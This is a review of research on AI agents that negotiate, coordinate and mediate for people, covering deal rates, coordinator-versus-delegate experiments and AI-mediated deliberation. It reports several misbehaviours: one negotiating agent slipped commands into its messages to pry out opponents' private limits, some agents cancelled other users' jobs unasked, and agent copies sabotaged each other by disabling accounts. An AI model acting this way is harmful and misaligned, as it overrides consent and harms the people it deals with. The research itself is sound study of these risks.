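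The main result was that agents with warmer prompts reached more deals. In the tenancy and job negotiations, this gave them higher total gains, even though they gained less per deal than colder agents. Dominant agents gained more per deal but created less value for the two sides together. Suppose, for example, that a warm agent reaches a deal in 80% of its negotiations and gains 50 points from each deal, while a cold agent reaches a deal in 60% and gains 60 points. The warm agent averages 40 points per negotiation and the cold agent 36.

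These are correlations, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. The most successful prompt across the main measures made its agent prepare at length before negotiating and hide its notes from the other side. The agent reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition. The rates in Liang and Xu's experiment were much higher, which suggests that near-perfect deal rates depend partly on having an accommodating opponent.

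The agent that won the most for itself slipped commands into its messages that made opposing agents reveal what they would accept, and then pressed them for it. Its opponents gave it some of the worst ratings in the competition. Vaccaro later warned in an interview with the MIT Sloan School of Management that others can easily trick agents into giving away private information. An agent that reveals its principal's lowest price can do the principal serious damage, so it may be safer to keep that number in a separate program that only approves or rejects offers.

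The competition and Project Deal may have produced different results because their instructions were so different. Competitors spent days testing and refining detailed strategies, while Anthropic's employees mentioned a preferred style in a short interview. The models also differed, and a weaker model may benefit more from being told how to prepare.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

People can hand over all or part of a negotiation. *Choose Your Agent* compares three degrees of control in an experiment with 243 people, who played in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips with private values and took turns proposing trades, such as seven red chips for three green. Everyone played one game with each kind of help, and could go without it on any turn. An adviser suggested a move that the player could edit, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate, if used, moved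 for the player, who could not stop it.

All three used the same Gemini model. When copies of the model played each other, they achieved 59.5% of the possible gains, compared with 53.7% for groups of people in an earlier study.

| Help available | Change in the group's gains | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 19% |

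The remaining 21% of players wanted no help. The changes are in percentage points of the possible gains, measured against the earlier groups without AI. Only the delegate's gain looked too large to be chance, and it no longer did after *Choose Your Agent* corrected for making three comparisons, so the delegate's advantage is a reasonable guess but not an established result.

Players may have lost some value by changing or ignoring good suggestions. They edited 29% of the adviser's proposed trades, more often making them smaller than larger, and only 30% changed an offer after hearing from the coach. But trades that began with the adviser created nearly as much value as those made by the delegate. The larger difference was in the trades that people proposed on their own, which were better in games with a delegate. Players may have learned from the delegate's offers, or better bargainers may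 have chosen to play for themselves when the alternative was to give up control. Time pressure may also have made the adviser and the coach less effective, since each turn lasted 60 seconds and the AI took about ten seconds to reply.

Many players liked the adviser because they kept the final say. *Choose Your Agent* proposes giving a delegate's owner a short period in which to veto a deal. This might preserve most of the delegate's gains while still leaving the final decision to the owner.

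### From two parties to many

A market with many traders is harder than a single negotiation, because a good offer can still lose to a better one. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers all bargained at once. They then used a matching algorithm, deferred acceptance, to select which of the agreed deals went ahead. Nine openly available language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two best purpose-built negotiating programs and won none. DeepSeek-R1 70B ended up with a partner only 2.5% of the time because it kept timing out on the researchers' computer. None of these models was close to the strongest of 2026, so the result applies more to cheap agents than to the best ones.

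Even in that market, only two parties had to agree to each deal. In Project Deal, agents traded for 69 people, but every sale had one buyer and one seller. Each trade in the three-player chip game was also between two players. An agent that dislikes an offer in such a market can look for another partner, and everyone else can keep trading.

An agreement that needs everyone's consent gives each party a veto. Suppose each party independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal. Two parties would both accept it 81% of the time, ten would all accept it 35% of the time, and fifty would all accept it about 0.5% of the time. Negotiators can revise a rejected proposal, but a change that wins over one party may lose another. Each party can also hold out for a larger share, like the tenth homeowner in Krier's bargaining club.

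The best-known early test of larger groups is LLM-Deliberation, introduced by Abdelnabi and colleagues in 2023. Its agents represent several parties with different interests and negotiate over several issues at once, and each has a private score for every outcome. GPT-4 did far better than earlier models. However, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues reproduced the test in 2026 and found that it ranks models less objectively than it first appeared to, and it is now mostly of historical value.

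Albayaydh and Zhao also had three agents try to divide five jobs among themselves. The agents succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts. But all three had to state exactly the same division in a strict format within six rounds, and the researchers acknowledge that the set-up was flawed. The format may have contributed more to the failures than any inability to compromise.

High deal rates in two-party trade are good evidence that agents can find a price that two people will accept. Almost no experiments have tested whether agents can get a larger group to agree, such as ten flatmates choosing a sofa. Experimenters could test this by having agents buy the same sofa for one person, then for groups of three and ten who must all agree on the model and on what each will pay. If the deal rate fell sharply as the groups grew, while groups of people bargaining for themselves still agreed, success in two-party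 markets would be a poor guide to whether agents can reach the larger agreements that optimists hope for.

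## Whether one agent per person works as well as one agent for all

A group could avoid much of the bargaining between delegates by using a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user. In the most direct comparison so far, coordinators usually did better than teams of delegates, and more than twice as well on one task. Giving the delegates clear instructions closed or even reversed the gap in some settings, but the coordinators did not get the same instructions. A coordinator also needs the trust of everyone it serves, and none of these experiments tested whether people would trust one.

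### Four shared resources

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios in which several people each want something from a resource that cannot satisfy them all. They compared a coordinator with two kinds of delegate team, one whose members could message one another and one whose members could not. The table gives the results for coordinators and for teams that could message, with two Claude models. The last row shows the percentage of runs in which the group honoured one user's request, and the other rows show results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

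| What the users share | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Testing time before a software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| A clinic's appointments | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| A group meal or trip | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max also generally did worse in teams. The researchers did not ask the Claude models for extended reasoning, which may have lowered the scores of both coordinators and teams.

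The computing budget shows the problem most clearly. Between 4 and 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight, and each job uses tokens, the units of text that a language model produces. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the group has 100 million. Nadia's jobs supply evidence for a launch decision on Monday. Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, though the later ones add less. Omar's jobs are routine, and Rosa's can wait until Friday. A sensible plan would run all of Nadia's jobs and about half of Viktor's, and cancel the rest.

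The jobs start automatically, so someone has to cancel the less important ones early. Otherwise, the jobs together use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in just over five hours, though most need fifteen hours to finish. That would explain why silent teams reached only 7% of the best outcome with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Talking helped, but many agents in large teams did nothing. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents took at least one action. In teams of 16, only 10% of Sonnet 5 agents and 25% of GPT-5.6-sol agents did. Larger teams also scored lower. Their low scores were associated with this inactivity, with late starts and, most strongly, with tokens used on jobs that never finished.

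Other agents were too ready to act. Any agent could cancel any user's jobs. Opus 5 agents never cancelled or shrank another user's job without agreement or warning, while the GPT and Qwen agents did so 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. A language model judged whether users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's. Runs with such interference usually produced more value than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because some jobs had to be cancelled, but few people would want an agent that lets a stranger's agent cancel their jobs.

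Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that either controlled every job or only advised the delegates. Every version with a leader beat the leaderless team at every team size. When the leader was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

That comparison is unfair to the coordinator because its instructions ended "Do your best for everyone", while every leader was told to put tokens where they did the most good and not to aim for equal shares. A coordinator with the leader's instructions might have done just as well. A leader that controls every job is also almost a coordinator, except that each user still has a delegate to speak for them.

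A leader can also make things worse. In the software setting, four users each want a correction added to a shared program before a deadline, but there is too little machine time to test all four. In the hardest scenario, adding a leader without guidance lowered the team's score from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. Giving Opus 5 delegates the release manager's order of priority, without a leader, raised their score to 97%. Sonnet 5 delegates scored 67% with the order alone and 95% when they were also told to drop the last correction on the list. Each result comes from about five runs, and the coordinator, which scored 79%, was not given this order either. But the results suggest that the delegates needed an agreed ranking more than a leader.

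### A clinic where silence sometimes helped

The clinic is fully booked, and urgent patients call during the morning. To fit one in, an agent must move a routine appointment to another time. Each caller has their own agent, so a team contains 17 to 52 agents.

In half of the scenarios, each urgent patient explains everything in one call, while in the other half the facts are spread over several calls. For example, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin rings to move next week's blood test. Later his daughter rings a different agent about her own inhaler and mentions that he started an antibiotic last night. The antibiotic can interact with warfarin, so he needs the test today, but neither call alone is enough to establish that. The table shows the percentage of urgent patients for whom the agents did everything required.

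| Model | One call, coordinator | One call, team | Scattered, coordinator | Scattered, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |

Missing information explains only some of the failures. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed when facts were scattered, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run. The agents offered these patients a later day more often than they moved a routine appointment. In Sonnet 5 teams, an agent had every relevant fact for 47% of the failed patients, so these teams more often failed to bring the facts together.

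Teams sometimes did better without messaging. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81.0% of urgent patients when they could not send messages and 69.5% when they could. Qwen3.8-max also did better without messaging, and only GPT-5.6-terra did better with it. Agents that could not send messages could still read the shared calendar and the notes on each patient's record, so they lost little information, and they may have saved time.

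Most of the delegates' failures disappeared when the researchers told every delegate to accept nothing less than a same-day visit, to act on news about a patient even when it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, compared with 84.3% and 74.2% for their coordinators. The coordinators never received these instructions, so they might have improved too. But the researchers had screened the clinic scenarios so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80%, which probably favoured coordinators in the original comparison.

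### Messages that arrive too late

In the last setting, delegates share a food order or a booking. In one scenario, Darius has coeliac disease. He has left a note asking his colleagues not to spend the team's budget on expensive certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two side dishes are enough.

Delegates almost always sent such a request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it before checking out in only 47% to 67% of completed orders. Paliskara and colleagues reran some of the failed Claude runs with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns, compared with 45.5% when the software was unchanged. Allowing only a leader to check out made almost no difference.

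Written house rules had a smaller effect than the block. They told delegates to wait until everyone had something in the order and to ask before changing another person's items. With these rules, Opus 5 teams honoured 58% of requests, up from 44% but still far below the coordinator's 88%. In 93% of the cases where these delegates changed someone else's items in a way that violated the request, they had not yet heard from that person's delegate.

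### Why identical agents get in each other's way

Copies of the same agent also tend to make the same choice when they have the same information, so when they need to divide something among themselves, they may all pick the same option or all hold back. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an early test in which 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another test, agents competing for a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

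Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, measured the cost of crowding. Nine agents each have one job and one last chance to submit it to a server. Server A can take six jobs and server B can take two. If $m$ agents choose A and $b$ choose B, the group finishes

$$\min(m,6)+\min(b,2)$$

jobs, so it can finish eight by sending seven to A and two to B. If all nine choose A, it finishes six. Greed cannot explain that result, because an agent that expects the other eight to choose A has only a six-in-nine chance there and would be certain to succeed at B.

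Yet with four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A. With the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the agents tended to choose the smaller server and finished 4.88 jobs on average. Even if each of the nine agents chose A with the ideal probability, about 74%, they would finish only 7.40 jobs on average, because too many would sometimes choose the same server by chance. They can do better than that only if they differ in some way.

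The researchers therefore gave agents a number between 0 and 1 without saying what it was for. The table shows the average number of jobs finished.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

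Sol agents chose server A about as often when every agent had its own number (158 times out of 216) as when each group shared one (160 times). With separate numbers, however, their choices varied within each group. Claude Haiku 5.5 did not use the numbers until Ezaki and colleagues added a rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and all others to A. It then finished 7.46 jobs.

Extra information can make crowding worse. In another version, 16 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A, the ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. The same thing happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the counts, the groups finished their jobs sooner.

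Yuan and colleagues, whose reasoning steps improved results in the fishery and its relatives, calculated how quickly such collisions add up. Two identical agents must collect eight balls, and a ball counts only if exactly one of them picks it. If they choose independently with the same probabilities, they pick different balls at most 7/8 of the time. With six, four and two balls left, the limits are 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2. The chance of finishing in four steps is therefore at most

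$$\frac{7}{8}\times\frac{5}{6}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{1}{2}\approx 0.27.$$

Calling one agent Leader and the other Follower did not by itself get them to make different choices. When the prompt also included the reasoning steps from the fishery, each agent took the part of the task that matched its label. Agents with this prompt completed 99.6% of tasks, including some that required both to pick the same ball. Agents that tried to predict each other completed 71.1%. The experiment used one small open model and allowed no messages. Delegates that can talk could agree on who goes where, although the computing teams often failed to do so.

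Mixing different models may not be enough either. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents built on six very small language models repeatedly decided whether to request a shared resource. Mixed groups that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than if they had decided by coin flip when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, but almost never when it could serve more.

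But the coin flips had an advantage because Johnson weighted them to match the capacity, which the agents did not know. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a separate program turned their demand forecasts into decisions, so the result is weak evidence about modern delegates. Mori and Johnson (2026) used larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. They also found that agents often did worse than coin flips and that more capable agents caused more failures.

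A coordinator does not have this problem, since one agent can simply send seven jobs to one server and two to the other.

### Problems that each agent leaves to the others

Dividing a task among agents can cause harm even when they all work for the same employer. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on ten consulting and two programming tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams served the business goals better but behaved less ethically. People rated 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing which came from teams. On average, they gave the teams' proposals an ethics score of 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

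Agents given a narrow part of the work, such as a financial forecast, tended not to consider the ethics of the whole plan. When some agents objected, the others ignored them and then stopped including them in emails. The gap nearly disappeared with the newer Opus 4.5 in the consulting tasks and one of the programming tasks. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with OpenAI's models.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*. They had either one agent or a manager with eight programmers build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to at most \$1,000, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27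 at \$4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at \$500 each would cost an average of \$1,445 per patient.

Teams left many more sepsis patients untreated than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 points with Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points with two weaker models.

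Much of the gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. However, the model that labelled these behaviours in the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

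Group chats and peer review among the agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. The idle agents in the large computing teams may have had a similar problem, since a leader with a clear standard helped there too. Delegates have even more reason to neglect the group, because each one's job is to serve the person it represents.

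### Whether people would accept a coordinator

Rivals may refuse to share a coordinator. They would have to tell it what they want and how much they want it, which negotiators try to hide, and whoever runs it could favour one side. Two companies or two governments arguing over a price would probably each want their own agent.

The computing scenarios avoid this problem because the users describe their needs honestly. Rosa admits that her jobs can wait until Friday, so a good coordinator gives her nothing. If she learns from this, she may call her next job urgent. Once everyone does the same, the coordinator can no longer reliably rank jobs by importance. A leader of delegates would have the same problem, but the people the delegates represent could at least keep their own agents if they stopped trusting the leader.

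Having one's own delegate offers limited protection, though. In the shared meals and trips, a coordinator honoured an individual's request about twice as often as a team that included that person's own delegate. Anthropic also tested delegates with incompatible instructions. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They soon began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts and repeatedly shutting down each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Even a truce could leave a user worse off, as in several runs where Mythos 5 agents held a contest between the languages and the losers gave up what their users had asked for.

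Refusing a coordinator also means relying on separate agents to pool what they know. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts that all four had favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were divided among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

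People who reject a common coordinator might still accept common rules. For example, a shop can refuse an order until the agent has read its messages, and a server can assign each agent a number. Neither rule requires anyone to hand over secrets or decisions. Someone still has to run the shop or the server, but that operator needs to know much less about the users than a coordinator does. Another compromise is a mediator that acts only for those who choose to delegate to it, as in *CoopEval*.

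These results suggest that using many agents, as Krier and ARIA prefer, leads to worse results when the users could have trusted a coordinator. Colleagues who share a computing budget often can, because their shared employer can set priorities and deal with complaints. Competing companies usually cannot, so a coordinator's higher score is of little use to them unless they can first agree on who should run it.

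## Whether AI mediators help people agree

AI mediators have helped small groups of people agree on written statements, and have helped others make better choices in a task with a right answer. But a test in which groups divided real money found no reliable increase in agreement. None of these experiments checked whether people later acted on what they had agreed.

In these experiments, the AI only proposes wording or guides the discussion, and the views are people's own. The mediators in *CoopEval*, by contrast, made players' moves for them. Forethought considers this kind of facilitation, where the AI leaves the views to people, the most achievable coordination tool.

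### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with a total of 5,734 UK residents.

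Participants usually worked in groups of five and never spoke to one another. Each communicated only with the machine, much as the parties to a dispute may meet a human mediator one at a time. A round on one question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
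3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, judging by what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats this process to produce several statements.
5. The members rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises the winning statement.
7. The machine drafts revised statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank them. They then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

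The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time, which stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five members prefer each of three similar drafts to a fourth, and the other two prefer the fourth. If only first choices counted and the three each picked a different draft, the fourth would win with two votes. In paired comparisons, each of the similar drafts beats the fourth by three to two, so one of them wins.

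### What the discussions changed

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These people had some training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the human mediators', but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's view.

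Beating amateurs by this margin is a modest achievement. The AI mediator's speed may matter more in practice, since it took seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

The round of criticism, which this comparison left out, seems to help. In the main experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine received them only some of the time. Members ranked the statements higher when it had received them.

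The discussions also left groups less divided. The researchers scored each group by the difference between the percentages of members on each side of the question. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, for example from 20 for a three-to-two split to 60 for a four-to-one split. Scores rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

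Groups became no less divided when people only read and rated one another's opinions, so mediation had an effect that exposure to other views alone did not. Human mediators may have a similar effect, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the AI's.

A mediator could reduce division by siding with the majority. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used software to place each opinion and statement on a scale between the two sides of the question. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%, more than the minority's share of members. People's own views still moved towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of divided discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

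Most of these participants came from an online research site. For a more representative test, the researchers recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, income and region. They took part in three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023, and their groups also became less divided. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them the researchers found some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction.

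| Position | Supported it before | Supported it after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the first two rows. Views on Brexit did not change. The sessions had no expert witnesses and the machine does not check facts, so participants may have come to agree more without becoming better informed.

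### From five people to a thousand

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) assesses what such a system could add to democracy. It starts from a problem that the political scientist James Fishkin described. A democracy struggles to include everyone, give them an equal voice and have them think carefully, all at the same time. A referendum can achieve the first two, and a citizens' assembly the last two.

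A model that can read a thousand opinions at once might ease this conflict, but the experiments tested groups of no more than five people. With a thousand people, the statement that wins the most approval may be short and bland. It would also be hard to check whether the statement reflects what people wrote or includes opinions that the model made up.

In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues propose having an AI mediator work in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator would look for common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Residents could inspect the statements it produced at every level. But a view held by a hundred of the residents might have only one supporter at each table and disappear in the first layer.

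The assessment also leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if the result mattered. Participants in the experiments had little to gain by lying. If the statement decided how a council spent its budget, a participant could exaggerate an opinion to move the wording closer to their view, as a homeowner in Krier's bargaining club could exaggerate a price.

### Tests with newer models

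*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators in live discussions. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a budget among three charities, and then each member chose a division. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the results, giving more weight to groups that agreed more. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups each held one discussion without AI and two with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, the AI mainly summarised, and in the other, it stepped in when it detected problems such as people agreeing without giving reasons.

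The AI did not reliably change how much a discussion increased agreement. There was little room for improvement, since the typical group scored 91 out of 100 for consensus after its first discussion. Participants still preferred having the AI, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But members' shares of the conversation were no more equal with the AI, and people sent slightly fewer messages, 14 per discussion instead of 15. Participants' feeling of being included is therefore weak evidence that a mediator has given everyone a say.

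The AI also changed where the money went. In discussions with the two versions of the AI, people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 and 3.8 percentage points less than in discussions without AI. In the transcripts, the AI appears to have repeated unusual proposals in its summaries, which may have made them seem more reasonable. Parisi and colleagues had not designed the study to measure such shifts, so the size of the shifts is uncertain. Still, an AI mediator can apparently affect a decision through what it repeats, even if nobody has told it to take sides.

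AI helped more when the task had a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool its facts to find the best one. In some groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued against early favourites. It was not told who the best candidate was. All three members chose correctly in 32.6% of groups without AI and in 56.5% of groups with it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

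Groups that shared one AI revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. Better sharing may not explain the whole gain, because groups with private AIs chose as well as those that shared one but revealed only 1.9 facts, and their difference from groups without AI could be chance. Groups with AI were also more likely to vote unanimously, which was required to succeed, so the AI may have helped partly by getting members to settle on one candidate. This task is easier than reconciling people who want different things, because members who have all the facts no longer have a reason to disagree.

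### Who would take part

The people in these experiments had all agreed to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 people in Germany about discussions they might join. Each person read about six tasks, such as summarising arguments or checking facts, three done by AI and three by people. When AI did the task, respondents' interest in joining was 0.30 points lower, on a scale where the average answer was 3.95. They also expected the discussion to be of lower quality.

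The average effect was small and depended on what people thought of AI. Those who saw large benefits and few risks showed little or no reluctance. Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarised or organised arguments, which is close to what the Habermas Machine does. But they rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may like AI mediation better once they have tried it, which would fit the favourable reactions in the UK experiments. But people have to decide whether to join an assembly before they have tried AI mediation. If those who distrust AI decline, the assembly will underrepresent them, even if the AI treats all participants fairly.

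### Whether consensus is the right aim

Some critics object to the Habermas Machine's goal as well as its methods. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises several of their arguments, including Volpe's point that Habermas did not say deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. On this view, a system that optimises for agreement may interfere with people's freedom to reason together on their own terms.

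Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that developers could prompt the machine to highlight where people disagree. But the version in the experiments chose statements by how highly it predicted members would rank them, so it could choose one that described a painful disagreement only if members were likely to view it favorably.

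Another critic, Palomo Hernández, argues that choosing a goal, training data and a voting rule all involve value judgments. Suppose four people would rate one draft 9 out of 10 and a fifth would rate it 1, while all five would rate another draft 6. A rule that maximizes the average rating would choose the first draft, which averages 7.4, but a rule that protects the least satisfied person would choose the second. Researchers tried both kinds of rule in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine.

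In 2026, Tessler and colleagues argued that an explicit rule has the advantage that people can see and change it. A human mediator's priorities may be harder to detect. But someone still has to choose the rule, and other choices are less visible. For instance, if the model that predicts rankings misreads people who write in non-standard English, those people lose some influence even though the voting rule treats everyone equally.

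Zaghouani proposes that software should link each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. The software would check each link by rewriting the clause without that contribution and comparing the two versions. Participants could challenge wording that misrepresented them, and people would have to approve every statement. These measures would help participants see how the software had used their words, but Zaghouani presents only a design and reports no test results.

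Other critics worry about what people lose when they stop talking to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in the computing magazine CACM, accepts the statistics on the Habermas Machine but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The 2026 assessment concedes that meeting in person can build trust that people may later need to carry out a plan.

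Agreeing on a statement also doesn't commit people to act on it. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's outputs as proposals that people can revise or reject. Participants who endorsed a statement about the minimum wage did not commit to paying that wage or voting for it. A mediator may help people choose a plan or draft a contract, but they still need a reason to keep to it, as players do in games without enforcement.

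### Deliberation or persuasion

When people change their minds after reading an AI's statement, they may have weighed one another's reasons, or the AI may have persuaded them. AI can persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI and people try to change others' views on British policy. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, raised agreement with a given position by 8.3 points out of 100. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for conversations with professional fundraisers.

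The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell whether the claims were true, so an AI can change people's minds without leaving them better informed.

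The Habermas Machine writes short statements based on what the group's members wrote. It does not aim to win an argument, and its statements are too short to overwhelm members with claims. The more strongly people endorsed the final statement, the more the other members' original views influenced them, as one would expect from deliberation. In the sessions with a representative sample, groups whose statements leaned to one side were not detectably more likely to move to that side.

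These checks make it less likely that the AI persuaded people, but they don't rule it out. The last one measured which side a statement favoured, so it could miss wording that covers both sides but makes one sound more sensible. All the groups also used the same AI mediator, and a slight influence from it could move them in the same direction, just as good arguments could. Researchers could test this by giving similar groups mediators built on different models. If the direction of the shift depended on the model, persuasion by the AI would be the more likely explanation.

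Researchers should also ask people for their views again months later, because Tessler and colleagues measured views straight after the sessions. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Shifts after mediation might last longer, since people had to write out their own reasons. If the shifts fade as quickly, an agreement could lose its support before anyone carries it out.

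### When agents deliberate in people's place

Even with an AI mediator, people have to write, read and criticise. *Habermolt* describes a public website that removes most of this work by having agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At regular intervals, it looks for open discussions it judges it has enough information to join, and takes part without asking the user. It writes an opinion, ranks the available group statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method then combines the rankings to pick the winning statement. Users can edit anything their agent has contributed, and a weekly email shows them the recent contribution that seems most likely to misrepresent them.

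By the May 2026 report, the site had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Agents' opinions resembled one another more when the agents worked from their notes alone (average similarity 0.745) than when they first interviewed users about the topic (0.649, from only 33 opinions). In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The underlying model may be filling gaps in the notes with its own typical answers. If so, agreement among the agents is weak evidence of agreement among their users.

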